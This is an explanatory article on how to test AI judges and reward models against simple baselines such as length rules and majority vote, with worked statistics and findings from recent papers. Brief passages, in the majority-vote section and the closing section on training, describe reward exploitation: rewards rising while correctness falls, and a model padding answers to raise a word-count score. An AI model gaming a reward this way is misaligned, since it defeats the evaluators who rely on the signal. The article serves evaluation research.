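When a model answers the same question many times, the simplest way to choose an answer is to take the most common one. This majority vote, also called self-consistency, needs no evaluator. It works because correct responses agree with one another, while incorrect ones tend to differ.

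Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 40% of 128 responses and spreads the rest over many different wrong answers. Majority vote will almost always be right. Best-of-N with a useless reward model picks a response at random, so it is right 40% of the time. A reward model that raised this to 70% would be a large improvement over a single response but still much less accurate than majority vote.

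Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, compared the methods with 128 responses per question. These are the percentages of MATH-500 problems solved with two reward models, ArmoRM and GRM:

| Model and reward model | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Majority of the bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ArmoRM | 51.6 | 60.7 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ArmoRM | 52.2 | 52.9 | 53.9 | 56.2 |
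| Qwen2.5 3B, ArmoRM | 60.6 | 66.4 | 67.1 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRM | 56.7 | 60.7 | 63.6 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 55.0 | 52.9 | 56.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GRM | 64.0 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 70.0 |

Majority vote beat best-of-N in five of the six rows, although one of those leads was within the margin of error. The largest gap was nine points. The pattern was less clear on other subjects, where best-of-N with Qwen and GRM was ahead by 0.5 to 1.5 points on three benchmarks and behind by 3.5 points on chemistry.

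The last two columns show that the reward models contained useful information. A weighted vote adds up the rewards of all responses that give the same answer. Majority of the bests draws many small random subsets of the responses, takes the highest-scoring response from each, and chooses the most common answer among them. It scored 2.1 to 4.6 points higher than plain majority vote in every row. Relying on the single highest score was the mistake, because one overrated response is enough to make the selection wrong. Both reward models date from 2024, and a more accurate one would lose less by selecting the highest-scoring response.

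Majority vote fails when the model's most common answer is wrong, and drawing more responses then makes the error more certain. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions. Such questions form a natural conflict set for testing whether a reward model can pick out a correct answer that most responses missed. Majority vote also needs short answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for open-ended writing such as a letter of apology.

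Some developers also train on the majority answer, rewarding each response that agrees with it. This can work well at first. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct because most wrong answers differed from the wrong majority answer and so received no reward. Longer training can undo this benefit. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

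### Choosing training examples

Training data selected by an evaluator should beat a random selection of the same size, as in Lambert's exercise on rejection sampling. The reward models in *Poolwise* passed a version of this test on HelpSteer.

Picking the longest examples is a harder baseline to beat. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) found that training on the 1,000 longest responses in a dataset beat training on examples chosen by an AI quality scorer. Long examples may be more informative or cover harder requests, in which case length was a better guide to their value than the scorer's ratings.

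But AI judges decided the result, and a model trained on long examples tends to write long responses, so the judges' preference for length could explain some of the advantage. To test this, a researcher could compare the trained models' responses at similar lengths or ask people to rate them. Selecting the longest examples is still worth including as a control because it takes little effort.

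## What should a reward model or judge have to show to count as better than a simple model?

A reward model or judge should at least score higher than a length rule. But a judge can beat that rule and still do little better than chance when the longer response is worse. Supporting a stronger claim requires several more comparisons, most of which reuse verdicts and labels the researchers already have.

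### A worked example

Suppose researchers give an AI judge and a length rule the same 1,000 pairs, for which people have already labelled the better response. In this invented example, the results are:

| | Rule right | Rule wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 520 | 200 | 720 |
| Judge wrong | 100 | 180 | 280 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The judge scores 72% and the rule 62%. They made the same choice in 700 pairs, which therefore have no effect on the difference. The judge's lead comes from the other 300, where it was right 200 times and the rule 100 times. A paired test takes this into account:

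standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Here b is the number of pairs that only the judge got right, c is the number that only the rule got right, and n is the total. The standard error is √290 / 1,000, or 1.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the 10-point lead runs from about 6.7 to 13.3. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate samples would give a wider interval, from 5.9 to 14.1. The choice of method matters more in small tests. With 150 pairs in the same proportions, only the paired interval would exclude zero.

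How impressive a 10-point lead is depends on how much room there was for improvement. Suppose another person agrees with the labels on 80% of pairs. The skill score is

(judge − baseline) / (human ceiling − baseline)

This is 10/18, or 0.56, against the length rule and 22/30, or 0.73, against chance. The judge scores lower against the length rule because anyone could gain 12 points over chance by using the rule alone.

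The skill score is sensitive to errors in the ceiling. If only 100 pairs had a second human label, the 95% interval for the ceiling would run from about 72% to 88%, and the skill score could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a dataset's "validation power" as the gap between the best surface-only predictor and the human ceiling. If length is the best such predictor in the example, the validation power is 18 points. If the gap were close to zero, a judge could match people on the dataset using surface features alone.

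### What the ten-point lead hides

The judge is right on 520 of the 620 pairs where the longer response is better (84%), but on only 200 of the 380 pairs where the shorter response is better (53%). Those 380 pairs are the conflict set for length. The 95% interval for the judge's accuracy on them is about 48% to 58%, so it may be no better than chance there.

The overall lead is still real. The length rule gets every conflict pair wrong, so a judge that guessed at random on those pairs would gain about 190 correct answers. It would score higher than the length rule overall unless it lost at least as many on the other 620 pairs.

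Label noise makes the judge's performance on the conflict set look worse than it is. Suppose a random 10% of the labels are wrong. The longer response is then really better in 650 pairs, and 65 of these are mislabeled and end up in the conflict set. A judge that correctly chooses the longer response in those pairs is marked wrong. Only 35 pairs leave the conflict set because of wrong labels. A perfect judge would therefore score 83% on the conflict set, compared with 94% on the other pairs.

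If the label errors are unrelated to the judge's mistakes, correcting for them raises the judge's accuracy from 53% to about 61% where the shorter response is really better, and from 84% to about 87% where the longer one is. Label errors therefore explain only a small part of the gap. With the same label errors, a judge that scored 72% overall without using length would get about 68% on the conflict set and 74% on the rest.

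### Does the judge add to what the cues already predict?

Psychologists say a test has incremental validity if it improves on predictions from information they already have. Researchers can check this for a judge by fitting one logistic regression that predicts the labels from shallow cues and another that also uses the judge's score, then comparing the two on held-out pairs.

In the example, based on length alone, the longer response has a 62% chance of being better in every pair. The judge chose the longer response in 700 pairs and was right in 520 of them, or 74%. When it chose the shorter response, the longer one was better 33% of the time. Using the judge's choice as well as length lowers the log loss from 0.664 to 0.590, compared with 0.693 for guessing, so the judge clearly adds information that length doesn't provide.

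A judge might add much less to a simple model that includes lists, headings and refusal phrases than to one with fewer cues. If the judge relied on all of these cues, it could beat each one separately but add nothing to a model that combines them.

The same method can show whether a judge misuses a cue. If a model that already has the judge's score predicts better when length is added, the judge has given length the wrong weight. A warning sign in the example is that the judge chose the longer response in 70% of pairs, while people preferred it in 62%.

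### The requirements and their cost

| What to report | Why | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned simple baselines on the same pairs | 72% means little without the 62% | Minutes of computing and some pairs for tuning |
| A paired interval for the difference | It is more precise than comparing separate margins | None, if the verdict on each pair is on file |
| A human ceiling from the same data | It shows how large a lead is possible | A second label on several hundred pairs |
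| The gain over a model that has the cues | The judge may only repeat them | One regression |
| Accuracy on a conflict set for each main cue | A clear lead can hide guessing | More labels, since only 38% of the example's pairs qualify |
| Results on new domains and new response models | Both judges and cues can fail elsewhere | New labels, often the largest expense |
| Labels that the same cue did not shape | A judge can share its labels' mistakes | Experts, or questions with checkable answers |
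| A control for the intended use, such as a random reward or a majority vote | Accuracy on fixed pairs may not carry over | Up to several training runs |
| Price and readability | They can decide between equally accurate evaluators | Almost none |

A developer who only wants to sort a few hundred responses can skip the training control, but anyone who claims that a judge is better in general needs to show everything on the list.

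### Giving the baseline a fair chance

Surface features can predict the labels of some well-known benchmarks fairly well. Chen and colleagues fitted predictors to features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short sequences of characters. On held-out pairs, the predictors correctly predicted 62.4% of the labels in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, 54.7% in RM-Bench and 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

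In RewardBench, always choosing the shorter response was right 59.7% of the time, but the sample of RewardBench pairs described earlier was almost perfectly balanced for length. A length rule's score can therefore depend on which pairs researchers use, so they should calculate it on the same pairs they use to test the judge.

The baseline should also see responses in the same format as the judge, because some cues appear only when two responses are side by side. Chen and colleagues argue that datasets look safer when a predictor sees one response at a time, but part of that contrast comes from comparing kappa with accuracy. On RewardBench, for example, kappa was higher for single responses (0.30) than for pairs (0.25).

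A baseline can lose just because nobody adjusted it to the task. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared AI judges with two standard toxicity classifiers on a scale from 1 to 7. The judges' average ratings were typically 0.16 points away from people's, while the classifiers' were 0.82 and 1.03 points too low. But one classifier, Perspective API, gives the probability that a text is toxic, and the researchers simply stretched this to the 1–7 scale, even though a 50% probability doesn't mean that a text is moderately toxic. Fitting a straight line to the 79 rated sentences set aside as examples would probably have removed most of the classifiers' average error.

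Whether a judge does better than a simple model can also depend on the measure. For sentiment, two programs based on word lists had a smaller average bias than the judges (0.05 and 0.02 points, compared with 0.07). They made larger errors on individual sentences, but these mostly cancelled out. The word lists could therefore be good enough for estimating the average mood of many posts, but a judge would be better for sorting individual ones.

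*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports an even simpler baseline, a rule that ignores the response and always gives the same rating. On HelpSteer2, this rule matched the human rating exactly in 60.0% of cases, while three inexpensive language models matched it in 39.2% to 54.6%. But a constant rating can't rank responses, and its kappa is zero, so the judges still provided information that the rule did not.

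### Resisting cues is not enough

A judge can pass every test for length bias by always returning the same verdict. Researchers therefore also need to check that its verdict changes when the quality of the responses changes.

Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims, and three people checked which edits made a claim go beyond its evidence. For example, "may improve performance in this basin" might become "improves performance in all basins". The researchers set each judge's threshold so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. At those thresholds, seven judges changed their verdict on only 32% of the edits that should have changed it. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 56%. These were mostly small or inexpensive models, so stronger judges may do better.

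*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) also distinguishes resistance from usefulness. In one of its studies, the judging setup passed every test of how it handles clones but failed both of the stricter tests of its usefulness for the task.

High average agreement can hide a similar failure. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) uses AI judges to look for faulty items in BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence should be grammatical. The judges agreed with the majority of people on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But a panel of three AI judges found only 11% of the faulty pairs, while the five people found 44%. Because 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, a rule that approved every pair would have been right 94.5% of the time.

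### Pooled labels and the human ceiling

Researchers often set the human ceiling too low. They combine several people's ratings into one label, measure how well a judge agrees with it, and compare the result with how well individual people agree with one another. This favours the judge, because a pooled label contains less random error than one person's rating.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ratings of code readability. Nine students had rated 124 pieces of code, and their agreement with one another was only 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha. The language model Mistral Large agreed with the pooled label at 0.28, so it appeared to do better than the students. The researchers then compared each student with the median of the other eight, and the students' agreement was 0.40. This removed the model's apparent lead, though its shortfall wasn't statistically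 significant with so few items.

Testing a judge only on disputed items can give it a false lead over human raters, even when the ceiling is fair. On code summaries that divided the raters, GPT-4 Turbo seemed to agree with the pooled label far better than people did. He and colleagues then tested a human rater in the same way, using summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. The human's lead was 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4 Turbo on the same summaries. Choosing items on which two raters disagree guarantees that those two look bad, so almost any other rater will look better by comparison.

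He and colleagues also propose a summary score that resembles the skill score. A scorer that draws ratings at random gets 0, a typical human gets 1, and items on which people agree count for more. In their example, three people rate one item 5, 5 and 5, another 4, 4 and 3, and a third 1, 3 and 5. A judge that rates the first two items 4 scores 0.60. Its rating of the third doesn't matter, because the human ratings of that item agree less than random ratings would. Since the floor is random scoring, a judge could get a respectable score by rating on length alone. Using the best simple baseline as the floor would fix this.

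The ceiling set by agreement between people should be measured on the same data as the judge's score. *MindTailor* (2026), which tests AI systems for emotional support, uses the 81% and 63% agreement between people that Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023. Those figures come from general chat questions, and people may agree more or less often about emotional support.

### Errors that judges share

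Agreement among AI judges is weak evidence that they are right. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, checked its judge on 300 human-labelled answers and found it 92.7% accurate, which is good evidence. It also cites the judge's agreement with four other AI judges as further support, but all five could be making the same mistakes.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared language models with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, and found that they shared many mistakes. On all seven datasets with graded ratings, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The researchers then gave three language models the 12 items from each dataset on which Jev was most confidently wrong. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected from how often they gave that answer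 to similar items. More expensive models from the same companies repeated 95% of the errors.

Some of these apparent errors may be due to doubtful labels. Of the 72 from datasets with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. But adding more AI judges would not settle which side was right. A panel's median verdict was not reliably better than its most accurate member in any of the study's conditions.

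A test can't detect errors that judges share if those judges also supply the labels. In a test of whether answers were correct, Vaugrante and Hagendorff accepted any verdict on which at least 90% of their 60 judge designs agreed, which settled 553 of the 600 labels. The judges were given the verified answers, so shared mistakes may have been rare, but any mistake that widely shared would have counted as correct. The same problem arises if an AI judge that prefers long responses labels the test data for another judge with the same preference.

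### Testing on new data

A judge's ranking on one benchmark may be a poor predictor of its ranking on another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tests 21 judges on three benchmarks and finds that some moved by as many as 14 places from one to another. Changing the language can be an even bigger change than switching benchmarks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers and finds that researchers tend to trust AI judges too much in multilingual settings and often rely on a single judge.

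Baselines can also fail on new data. When Chen and colleagues fitted a surface predictor on one dataset and tested it on another, its kappa was only 0.16 in one case and 0.11 in the other. The predictor had mostly learned patterns specific to the first dataset.

Testing on answers from new models matters for a similar reason. On LFQA, a set of long answers to questions, Rao and Callison-Burch tested a baseline that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written each answer. It matched 68.1% of the human labels, and no judge did significantly better or worse. That baseline would be useless if every answer came from a new AI system, but a judge that evaluated the content of the answers should still work.

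Surface features can also help predict where a judge will fail. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared eight human raters with 17 small language models on 1,600 news summaries. They first used a statistical model to adjust for the quality of each summary, the strictness of each rater and the difficulty of each criterion, then used the remaining deviations to identify which cases were hard for people and which were hard for the judges.

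A regression was then used to identify the cases that were easy for people but hard for the judges, based on features such as length, word frequencies, and the number of digits and negations. Its AUC was 0.63 overall and 0.72 for ratings of relevance. These scores are modest, but the regression could still help a developer decide which cases to send to a person. Developers have to find the useful features separately for each task. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), for example, finds that on three of its six datasets, judges generally became less accurate as outputs grew longer.

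### When the scores tie

Failing to find a significant difference does not show that two evaluators are equally good. *PersonalAI 2.0* (2026) compares an AI judge's marks with people's using McNemar's test, a paired test based on the counts b and c above. It finds no significant difference in 14 of 15 comparisons and treats this as validation of the judge. But a test on a small sample can miss a large difference. McNemar's test also finds no difference if the judge wrongly accepts 50 answers and wrongly rejects 50 others, because the judge and the people then accept the same number of answers. The paper's average kappa of 0.88 is much better evidence.

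Rao and Callison-Burch call two judges tied only if the 90% interval for their difference lies within five points of zero. Of Jev's 27 comparisons with language models, 8 showed a significant difference, 8 were ties and 11 were inconclusive. Treating every non-significant result as a tie would have produced 19 ties. They chose the five-point margin after seeing the data, but setting it in advance would be better.

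If two evaluators tie, price is a good reason to choose between them. Jev cost about six cents for all nine datasets in the study, and the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much. Readability can also matter, because a user can see exactly why a five-feature formula preferred a response and correct a weight that looks wrong. That isn't possible with Jev or a large reward model.

### What existing checklists ask for

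Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis finding that fewer than 8% of text-generation studies with an AI judge explicitly validated the judge against people. Several recent papers offer checklists or tests that could improve this. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides 45 questions for researchers to answer about a judge. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of methods for getting content cited by AI search tools, has a six-point checklist. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-step test of whether a judge marks answers as people do.

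| Source | Does it ask for a simple baseline? | What else it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, the best surface-only predictor | A human ceiling with an interval, and a test with shuffled labels |
| *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* | Partly, a measure that needs no judge, such as clicks | A human-labelled sample and random order |
| Chehbouni and colleagues | Only "What are the baselines, if any?" | Costs, hard cases and evidence of validity |
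| *Reliability without Validity* | No | Correction for chance, and at least two benchmarks |
| He and colleagues | No, only a random scorer | A held-out human rater and results by level of agreement |
| Han and colleagues | No | Correlation and kappa with three human raters |

*Judge's Verdict* tested 54 judges, of which 27 passed, but it didn't include a simple baseline that could have shown how demanding the test was. A word-matching rule would have been easy to add, because the judges compare answers with a reference.

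*Reliability without Validity* also recommends paying less attention to verbosity bias, which was very small in all 21 judges. That may be reasonable when auditing judges, but it is not a reason to drop the length rule. A benchmark's labels can correlate with length even if the judge has no bias towards it, and interpreting the judge's score then requires the length rule's score.

### Can researchers choose a baseline that will lose?

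The people who build a judge usually choose what to compare it with, so they can pick baselines that are easy to beat. The best protection is to fix a short list of baselines before the test and tune them on the same data as the judge. For pairs of chat responses, the list could include a rule that prefers the longer response, a rule that prefers the shorter one, word overlap with a reference if there is one, and a fitted model with a few interpretable features.

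Critics can make the opposite mistake by searching for a baseline that beats the judge. If someone tried 20 unrelated, useless cues on 1,000 test pairs and then picked the cue and direction that scored best, that cue would score about 53% by luck. The baseline should therefore be tested on held-out pairs, just as the judge should.

### Are human labels the right target?

People sometimes choose the longer or more flattering response over the more accurate one. A judge that recognized accuracy could then score lower than a rule that picks the longer response, because the labels were wrong. Chen and colleagues found that their surface predictors did best on MT-Bench's human votes, but they could not tell whether length had swayed the voters or the dataset had some other weakness.

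The right labels depend on the claim. Human votes can test whether a judge predicts what people will choose, but testing whether it recognizes correct answers requires questions with verifiable answers. Researchers should run the length rule on those questions too, because correct and incorrect answers can differ in length.

If the labels are in doubt, experts can start by reviewing the pairs on which the judge and the baseline disagree. In the worked example, that means 300 pairs instead of 1,000. Correcting any other label would change both scores equally, so the difference between them would stay the same.

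### Would a simple rule fail sooner in training?

A language model trained to maximize a word count would usually exploit it sooner than it would exploit a large reward model, because it can learn to write longer answers faster than it can find the reward model's errors. A word count is therefore a poor reward, but it can still serve as a check on a judge.

The judge in the example chose the longer response in 70% of pairs, so padding might well raise its scores, just as it raises the length rule's. To test whether the judge is a better training signal than the rule, researchers could train one model with each, using the same prompts and number of steps, and have people compare the responses at similar lengths. The result is hard to predict, since length-only training did about as well as learned rewards in the experiments by Singhal and colleagues.
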